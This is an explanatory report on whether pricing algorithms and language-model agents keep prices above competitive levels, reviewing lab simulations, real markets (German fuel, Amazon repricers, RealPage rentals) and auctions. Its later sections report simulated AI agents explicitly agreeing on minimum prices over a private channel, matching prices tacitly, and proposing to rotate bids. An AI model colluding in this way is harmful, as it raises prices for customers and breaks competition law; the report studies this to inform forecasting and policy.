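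Newer methods are faster but have not clearly solved the problem. Frick's programs needed about 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price change an hour, and gained on average only about 30 per cent of the possible extra profit, less than the 40 per cent that random pricing would bring. Another of Frick's methods passed 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months, but its programs charged high prices whatever the rival did.

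A firm could first train its program in a simulation, but what the program learns depends heavily on its training partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain share fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. As the programs kept learning, the share recovered most of the way within tens of thousands of periods, which would take weeks or months at 30 price changes an hour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, and the equivalent share for prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Pre-trained programs are therefore unlikely to collude immediately with new partners, but those that keep learning in a live market might begin colluding much sooner than the original experiment suggests.

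Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that the competitors in these experiments are unrealistically alike. They use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. Den Boer and colleagues think rivals might need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their programs this closely. Siegieda (2026) reports that an earlier version of the work showed that simpler algorithms can exploit Q-learning programs, which makes the market more competitive.

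This is a good reason to doubt that firms will end up colluding if each chooses Q-learning independently. It is less reassuring if competitors buy their software from the same supplier, because their programs could then be very similar even without an agreement.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

Even where prices rise, the cause may be that the programs explore too little. Each program forms many of its estimates early on, while its rival is still choosing prices at random. As the experimenting fades, both settle on a high price and almost stop trying others. Because they rarely undercut, they don't correct their outdated estimates of what undercutting would earn, and prices stay high even though a cut would be profitable.

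Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favour this explanation. They found that programs react to a forced price rise much as they do to a cut. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices whichever of the 225 possible situations they started from. Prices in those pairs would therefore have recovered after any disturbance, so the recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of a punishment scheme. They also paired each program with a rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut this rival.

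Changing how programs explore can remove the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Asker and co-authors in which short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that programs also compete rather than collude when they experiment more with low prices.

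But retaliation seems to have some effect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a forced one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. The profitable departures they found were planned around the rival's reaction, and a program that has stopped experimenting is unlikely to find such a departure.

Customers pay the same whether poor exploration or punishment keeps prices high, but a forecast depends on which it is. If the cause is poor exploration, prices should fall once a seller adopts software that searches more thoroughly. A working punishment scheme would survive that change. Frick found that some more advanced programs learned effective punishments, which suggests that better software won't always restore competition.

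### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high without sellers threatening each other or failing to maximise profit. Economists have tended to assume that one or the other was necessary.

Their proof concerns "no-regret" programs, which over time earn at least as much as they would have by sticking to any single price. Programs that meet a stricter standard, "no-swap-regret", also could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. If both sellers use the stricter kind, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied the case where only one seller does.

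In a hypothetical market, two sellers with no costs offer the same good. The cheaper seller wins every customer, and nobody will pay more than 1. Seller A uses a no-swap-regret program. Seller B ignores A's prices and sets its own at random. In 37 per cent of rounds, B charges the maximum of 1. In the rest, it draws a price between 0.37 and 1, with the odds chosen so that A earns the same on average whatever it charges in that range. For example, A wins 92 per cent of rounds at a price of 0.40 and 46 per cent at 0.80, and earns about 0.37 a round at both prices.

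B can shift the odds very slightly so that A earns most by charging just below 1, and A's program learns to charge that. B undercuts A in 63 per cent of rounds, and each earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

Neither seller can gain by changing its method. A is already charging its best price against B. If B always charged slightly less than A, A's program would learn to undercut B, and the high prices would disappear.

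B doesn't need to get the odds exactly right. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices rise well above the competitive level if B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The increase they could prove is small, but their numerical results suggest prices of at least 0.74 of the monopoly level. The proof covers two sellers and assumes customers buy the same total amount whatever the price. It therefore shows that high prices are possible without threats, but not that they are common.

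Researchers disagree about whether this is collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the computer scientist Jason Hartline argues it is not, because collusion is "a two-way thing" and a single seller must be able to avoid colluding. The behavior is at most a borderline case of tacit collusion, since A's program responds to B's prices but B never responds to A's.

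## What have pricing algorithms done in real markets?

Researchers who study live markets rarely know which sellers use pricing software, what the software does, or what prices would have been without it. The strongest evidence so far comes from German petrol stations, where a public database records every price change.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German fuel stations have had to report new prices to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. The same data let each station's software track competitors' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the database to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

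No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's authors, describes four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. The study counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

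Stations that adopted pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. To get around this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may subsidise new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per cent. The estimate would be misleading if the brands that promoted the software changed their pricing in some other way at the same time.

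Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins stayed the same if only some stations adopted the software, but if all of them did, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than in areas where none had. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. A 2021 working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated a similar increase for areas with two stations, of 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre.

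The working paper also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Over the same period, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. One would expect this pattern if the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. The Q-learning programs in the laboratory experiments could not have learned this within a year, but Clark and Ershov explain that commercial programs first train on past prices and sales.

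It is less clear that the stations' programs learned this independently. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations in Germany adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so neighbouring stations may have run the same program. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software, because the price data do not show which product a station uses. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the fuel brands or software firms.

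### Repricing rules on Amazon

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports that "repricers" are still far more common in online retail than learning programs. A repricer follows rules that the seller chooses, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest competitor, but never less than 20 dollars". On Amazon, sellers use repricers to win the "Buy Box", the offer that shoppers see first, which usually goes to the cheapest seller.

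*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) uses data from a company that reprices for Amazon sellers. At first, sellers that started using algorithmic repricing cut their own prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by about 10 per cent.

Repricing companies then developed "resetting" rules to escape these price wars. Suppose two sellers start at 30 dollars and undercut each other by a few cents at a time. When the price reaches 20 dollars, one seller's program raises its price back to 30. The other's rule is to charge slightly less than its competitor, so it raises its price to 29.99, and the cycle begins again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent after one seller adopted such a rule.

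A fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 11.4 per cent would return the price almost exactly to where it started. Musolff measured the two effects separately, though, so they may not apply to the same products. Price cycles were still rare, even among products with at least one seller that used a repricer. But Musolff's model suggests that cycles could become much more common, and that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price.

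Resetting is a form of tacit coordination but not emergent, because people designed the rule to draw competitors' prices up. Companies that sell repricers have a reason to encourage this, since customers who avoid price wars earn more and are more likely to keep subscribing. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested the effect of such encouragement in a laboratory. Participants set up pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones, and the rules then competed for 50 periods. Most of the features borrowed from real products, including a warning about price wars, raised prices. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule.

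In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied sellers that automate both their prices and their advertising. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, they found that algorithms can lower prices where shoppers compare few products, and raise them above the competitive level where shoppers compare more. Berman gives toothpaste as an example of the first case and electronics as an example of the second.

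### Higher prices from faster updates

Prices can also be higher simply because some sellers update theirs faster than others. A 2021 draft of Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online sellers. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. The daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

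To see why, suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 100 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (the other's price) units a week. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging 25 when the other does too, and each earns 1,875 a week.

Now suppose one shop can change its price only on Sundays, and the other responds immediately. The slow shop knows that the fast one will undercut any price it sets, and that if it charges less, the fast shop will too. It does best by charging 28.57, and the fast shop then charges 26.19. Both are better off, and the fast shop earns more despite its lower price, about 2,058 compared with 1,905 for the slow shop. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe the slower sellers as "giving up" on price competition, and stress that this is not collusion.

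Brown and MacKay simulated the same five retailers with equally fast pricing technology. In their 2021 draft, they estimated that the actual differences in technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. The estimates depend on their model of how shoppers choose between retailers, and nobody has observed these retailers competing at equal speeds.

Brown and MacKay also show that prices can rise when every seller uses an algorithm that reacts to the others, even without a scheme of reward and punishment. They suggest this could explain the German results just as well as collusion does. An investigator would therefore need to know how fast each seller updates its prices and what rule it follows before concluding that high prices come from collusion.

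Simple pricing rules can raise prices by accident. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates raised the prices by about 27 per cent, until the book cost nearly 24 million dollars. This was not collusion, since a price that no customer will pay benefits neither seller.

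### RealPage and the rental market

In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to their complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage current, private data about their apartments, including the rents tenants actually paid, and the software used this pooled data to recommend a rent for each apartment. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the complaint alleges that RealPage pressed them to accept, partly through a setting that accepted recommendations automatically.

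Pooling matters because advertised rents reveal only part of what competitors charge. A landlord who raises rents alone risks empty apartments. The risk is smaller if the recommendation reflects the rents nearby landlords actually collect, and smaller still if those landlords follow the same software's recommendations.

Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), combined data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 with records of which landlords had adopted pricing software, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 in December 2024. Both estimates depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed. Calder-Wang and Kim also found a benefit. Landlords with the software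 raised rents more in booms but cut them more in downturns, which suggests that some of the software's effect came from better forecasting.

The litigation began soon after the news organisation ProPublica investigated the software in October 2022. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department agreed on a proposed settlement in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data used to train it would have to be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

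The dispute continued after that settlement. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the Justice Department reached a proposed consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, with another large landlord. A federal court also let a group of states continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia secured more settlements in a separate case. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a similar lawsuit over pricing software used by Atlantic City hotels, ruling only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. Several governments have also passed or proposed laws on pricing algorithms.

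RealPage is not a clear case of emergent collusion, because people decided to pool the data and built the software to use it, and the landlords chose to supply it. If rents rose as a result, this did not require any program to learn that cooperation is profitable. The case is still relevant to a forecast because it shows how competitors can coordinate through a common supplier without contacting one another. Sellers that all take pricing advice from the same language model might do so too, even if nobody designed the model for that purpose.

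### Prices set by language models

No published study appears to have tested whether language-model agents collude in a live market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) explains that firms started using these models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think such collusion isn't happening.

Language models already influence real prices. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a pricing system that serves millions of individual sellers a day on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The system finds similar items listed in the previous 90 days, and a language model compares them with the seller's item and suggests a price. The seller can accept it with one click or change it.

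Wang and colleagues report how accurate the price suggestions are and how they affect sales, but not whether they weaken competition. Tacit collusion between these sellers seems unlikely, because someone who sells a single used phone has no future sales to protect and little reason to fear retaliation. But one model suggests prices to very many competing sellers, so any tendency to suggest high prices would spread across the whole marketplace. Each new suggestion also draws on recent listings, some of which the model helped to price.

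Professional sellers seem to use AI mostly for work other than pricing. Marketplace Pulse's 2026 survey, *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI*, found that 83.4 per cent of marketplace sellers used AI in their business. The most common uses were improving product listings, at 63.5 per cent, and creating images and videos, at 49.2 per cent. This may change soon. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, note that software vendors now offer designs for merchant agents that connect to a shop's stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve. If a person reviews every change, the agents cannot respond to one another within minutes as repricers do, but this delay disappears if the owner approves everything without reading it.

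### How long it takes to see an effect, and to discover it

In Germany, margins began to rise about a year after neighbouring stations adopted the software, so someone who checked after six months would have found no increase. On Amazon, an early check would have been even more misleading, because repricing first lowered prices and the rules that raised them came later.

The effects took longer to discover. The first version of the German study appeared about three years after the software spread, even though every price was on public record. Musolff needed a repricing company's private data from August 2018 to March 2020, and the finished study came out in 2026. Landlords were using rent-setting software by the mid-2000s, but the first lawsuits against RealPage came in 2022, and some claims were still unresolved in 2026.

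Language-model agents might affect prices sooner, because they do not have to learn by trial and error in the live market. Researchers would still need just as long to obtain prices, work out who uses which agent and rule out other explanations. If sellers hand pricing to such agents on a large scale in 2027, a delay like the German one would put the first convincing study in about 2030. Published proof by the end of 2027 is therefore much less likely than collusion by then. The gap would be smaller if a marketplace or software company investigated its own records and published the results.

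## Do language-model agents keep prices high when nobody tells them to?

No published study has looked at language-model agents setting prices in a live market, so the evidence comes from simulations. In most of these, agents told only to make a profit keep prices above the competitive benchmark. The size of the gap depends on which model the agents run on, what they can see and whom they compete with.

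### Two agents and two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues put two agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The agents ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and set prices for 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received its seller's cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The model has no memory between rounds, so each agent also wrote plans and insights for its next turn.

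The two sets of instructions, P1 and P2, differed only in their last few lines. P1 repeated the focus on profit and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". P2 mentioned selling more by charging less and suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data.

Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Over the last 50 rounds, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, and their profit gain share was about 55 per cent. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level.

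When Fish and colleagues asked P1 agents whether lower prices sell more, the agents consistently answered yes, so the extra sentence in P2 added no new knowledge. It seems to have changed what the agents concentrated on. A shop owner would find this effect hard to anticipate because neither prompt looks suspicious. Asking the model does not help either, because GPT-4 replied that it would not help a seller collude.

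The high prices also appeared when demand varied slightly at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the agents bid in auctions instead of setting prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, but the profit gain share was only 43 per cent. Two sellers both charging a steady 1.79 would have reached about 89 per cent, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, rounds or sellers.

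Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76 per cent of P1 runs and 29 per cent of P2 runs, and the average P2 price was below the benchmark. The finding that the wording affects prices has therefore held up better than the finding that both versions lead to high prices.

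### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for an explanation. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether an agent's plans affect prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set its price again. Across 3,024 of these tests, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. Substituting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered prices by 0.038.

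Concern about price wars therefore raises prices, but the increase of 0.039 is small compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each test measured a single round, and the effect might build up over a whole run. The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents. Fish and colleagues infer that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention price wars.

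The agents retaliated only mildly. When one P1 agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower on average. Under P2 the difference was about a fifth of a cent. Both responses were far weaker than that of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs. A seller that undercut these language-model agents would probably have profited. The agents seem to have avoided price cuts because they expected a price war, although their competitor was unlikely to start one.

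If so, telling agents to care less about the future should weaken the effect. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to P2 saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Perhaps mentioning the future made the agents think about it more.

### Copies of one model

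In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents competed in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

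Anthropic then removed every direct communication channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, and Anthropic does not report how the matched prices compared with a competitive benchmark.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices without coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

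The same thing happens with prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran simulated markets with four sellers and found that every seller using Google's Gemini opened at 3.00 and every seller using Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50, with no exceptions in 220 cases. Normally, sellers that cannot communicate have to find a common price by trial and error, but copies of one model may start with one. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse mathematically how collusion can become easier when two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model.

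Similarity can also hurt the agents. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could talk to one another, but they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which was so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half the profit it would have made under competition. This suggests a shared mistake rather than collusion.

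Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different information and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### When the sellers differ

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests whether high prices survive such differences. Most of its agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The instructions gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a factor of 0, which counts only the current round's profit. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

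Two patient agents settled at a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive benchmark, while two myopic agents settled at the benchmark. When a patient agent was paired with a myopic one, prices were 10 per cent above the benchmark.

Unequal information had a larger effect. When one patient agent could not see its competitor's past prices, the increase was only 7 per cent. In a typical run, the agent with less information kept its price at 1.60 and did not respond when the other tried charging more. The better-informed agent then undercut it at 1.55.

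Pairing a language-model agent with a trained Q-learning program also kept prices low. The two never settled on stable prices, and the lower of their final prices was 2 to 8 per cent above the benchmark, depending on whether the program was still learning. But pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made little difference to the price, which was still 21 per cent above the benchmark. The agents took more than twice as long to settle.

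These results depend heavily on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31. Differences between the agents, which were supposed to break up collusion, again lowered prices, but only to 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal information. Both are still above 1.93, the monopoly price that a perfect cartel would charge. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

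### Why three sellers charged more than two

The same study varied the number of patient agents. Prices were 22 per cent above the benchmark with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The fall after three sellers fits the theory that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, but the rise from two to three does not.

All these percentages use the two-seller benchmark of 1.47, which is wrong for larger markets. Each extra seller in this simulation adds a slightly different product. The added competition lowers the competitive price, and the wider choice raises the monopoly price because fewer customers leave without buying. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, give both prices for three sellers, and Lee gives them for four. The prices for five can be calculated with the same demand formula.

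| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Increase over 1.47 | Increase over the market's own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

The jump from two sellers to three is even larger when measured against the right benchmark, which is the monopoly price for each number of sellers. The three agents charged exactly the monopoly price, whereas the two agents got about 73 per cent of the way there. The monopoly price is only 7 cents higher with three sellers, which explains about a third of the 20-cent difference in the prices the agents charged.

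Round numbers may explain the rest. With three sellers, the monopoly price happens to be 2.00, an obvious figure for agents to settle on when they cannot talk. The average over the ten runs was 2.00, with very little variation. Changing the currency so that the monopoly price is no longer round would be a simple test. Fish and colleagues similarly multiplied prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model reacted to particular units.

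In theory, all four markets could have sustained the monopoly price. That requires a discount factor of at least about 0.4 with two sellers, 0.5 with three and 0.6 with five, and the agents' instructions set it at 0.95. Finding a common price probably became harder with more sellers. The agents took an average of 195 rounds to settle with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four, and they never settled with five.

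The corrected figures also weaken the conclusion that collusion disappears with five sellers. Prices were still 15 per cent above the competitive level, and this is an underestimate because the study reports only the lowest price in the final round for runs that never settled. Lee and Park, who mainly studied whether agents' written reasoning reveals collusion, tested nine models and found that all three proprietary models kept prices above the benchmark with three sellers.

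### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well use agents from different companies. Lee tested such mixes with the cheapest versions of four models: Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention competitors' strategies.

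| Market | Average price | Profit gain share |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents had the lowest profits but were not competing hard. Their plans amounted to staying close to the other sellers' prices, and in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled. An investigator who looked only at profits would have mistaken the agents' behavior for competition.

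Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The profit gain share averaged 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Lee attributes the differences between the mixed markets to how each model starts and when it stops adjusting its price. Gemini opens high and, like Claude, nearly stops changing its price after about 30 rounds. Markets with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at high prices, provided the other model also settled. DeepSeek undercuts more, and it pulled Claude's prices down before Claude stopped adjusting them. In the market with one seller of each model, a single Gemini seller was not enough to keep prices up, and half the runs ended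 near the competitive level. The evidence that mixing models protects against high prices comes mainly from this last market, since none of the effects in the two-model markets was statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Who gains in a mixed market

The sellers that kept prices high did not earn the most. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That 6-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain share of 87 per cent, against 59 per cent for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The order changed slightly in the market with one seller of each model, where Claude earned the most.

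The gap persisted because undercut sellers rarely responded. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller 18 per cent. This resembles the weak retaliation that Fish and colleagues measured. In their study too, when a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, the P1 agent charged more and the P2 agent earned more.

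The sellers being undercut would earn less if they all switched to the more aggressive agent, because prices would fall. If both Gemini sellers in the mixed market switched to DeepSeek, all four sellers would be using DeepSeek, and the profit gain share of the two that switched would drop from 59 to about 24 per cent. A single seller might still gain by switching alone, but Lee did not test that case.

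### What to expect in real shops

If high prices are a robust tendency, as Fish and colleagues suggest, they should appear in many kinds of markets soon after competing shops let language-model agents set their prices. At one price change an hour, the two patient agents in the fragility study would have met the study's test for stable prices in about eight days, compared with 97 years for the Q-learning programs.

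If high prices instead result from using identical, patient agents in simplified simulations, price increases should mostly occur in markets with few sellers, similar software and equal information. In other markets, ordinary differences between sellers should keep prices close to the competitive level.

Some conditions that lowered prices in the laboratory are unlikely to protect real customers. Few owners would tell an agent to ignore all future profit, and the milder instruction that Fish and colleagues tried had no effect. Online shops can usually see one another's prices, so few of their agents would be as poorly informed as the one in the fragility study. Q-learning programs are also much rarer in online retail than repricers that follow simple rules. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents facing simple undercutting rules learned to set a high price for the rules to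 follow.

How a shop sets up its agent may matter more. Bichler and colleagues studied markets where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. Standard learning programs usually lower their prices towards cost in such markets. Agents that saw every past price and set a new price each round still kept prices high. Agents that received a summary and chose a mix of prices to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. The second method needs far fewer calls to the model, so shops that sell cheap goods have a reason to prefer it even if they have never thought about collusion.

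An owner could also tell the agent not to collude. In the fragility study, this cut the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. But in the markets simulated by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, banning collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, while enforced market rules did. An owner whose agent earns good profits has little reason to try either.

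Real markets are also messier than any of these simulations. Costs change, stock runs out, new sellers arrive, and a shop may price thousands of products at once. Fish and colleagues varied demand only slightly. Larger disturbances could make it harder for agents to settle on a common price, or to tell whether a competitor cut its price to win customers or to clear old stock.

The tendency seems real but conditional. It has appeared in models from several companies over more than two years, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one experiment. But it can nearly vanish when the wording or the competitors change, as it did with Garra's P2 agents and in Lee's market with one of each model. Higher prices are most likely where a few shops sell similar products, can see one another's prices, and use agents that rarely undercut.

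Researchers could eventually test the two views by comparing real markets where all the shops use one company's agent with markets where they use several companies' agents. If the tendency is robust, prices should rise in both kinds of market. If it depends on identical agents, prices should rise mainly where all the shops use the same company's agent. Lee's results suggest that the number of companies matters less than which models their agents run on.

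## What happens in auctions and financial trading?

Unlike a shop, which posts its own prices, an auction or exchange collects offers and applies rules to decide who trades and at what price. In simulations, changing just one of these rules can make learning programs start or stop competing.

### First-price and second-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders collude by keeping their bids low, which reduces the seller's revenue.

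In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, bid against each other in first-price and second-price auctions. The item was worth 1 to each program, and bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In either auction, competing bidders should both bid 0.95. The programs did so in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction the seller received only 0.24 on average.

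The programs kept no record of earlier bids, so they could not have learned to punish each other. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing and tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, less than its estimate for 0.30, so both tend to drift back down. In a second-price auction, a winner that bids 0.95 pays no more than one that bids 0.35, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

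Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. One was that low bids were harder to discover in the second-price auction, so they started the programs in both auctions at a bid of 0.40. Second-price bids still rose to the competitive level, while first-price bids stayed low.

Low bids disappeared when the auctioneer revealed the lowest bid that would have won. A program could then calculate what every other bid would have earned. Once its rival bid 0.35, the program calculated that 0.30 would earn nothing and stopped returning to it. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price rule.

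More capable bidders may respond differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with a memory could use the information to take turns winning. Fish and colleagues' language-model bidders received the same information after each round and still kept their bids down.

The best auction rule also depends on the bidding software. Rawat (2023) compared several kinds in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*. With simple Q-learning, the rule made almost no difference to revenue on average. Programs that also used information about each auction produced more revenue under the second-price rule. The result reversed for budget-pacing software, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions and is the main type on large advertising platforms. The number of bidders generally mattered more than the auction rule or how the programs learned.

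Budget pacing can also look like collusion. A bidder running out of money bids less to make it last, which reduces the seller's revenue just as coordination between bidders would. A platform that mistook pacing for collusion and switched to second-price auctions could lose even more revenue.

### Buyers and sellers with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents could message one another as well as trade. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, who made sealed offers over eight rounds. When a buyer and a seller matched, they traded at the midpoint of their offers. The instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit and said that another system handled risk checks. Agents could choose to stay silent, and the instructions didn't suggest what to write in messages.

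Models from every major developer used the channel to propose minimum prices or other joint plans. One agent running on xAI's Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". OpenAI's o3 model then read the game logs and rated how illegal the agents' conduct was on a scale of up to 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75 per cent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 71 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta. o3 also graded itself, scoring 7 or more in 51 per cent of games. The write-up mentions no human check of the scores.

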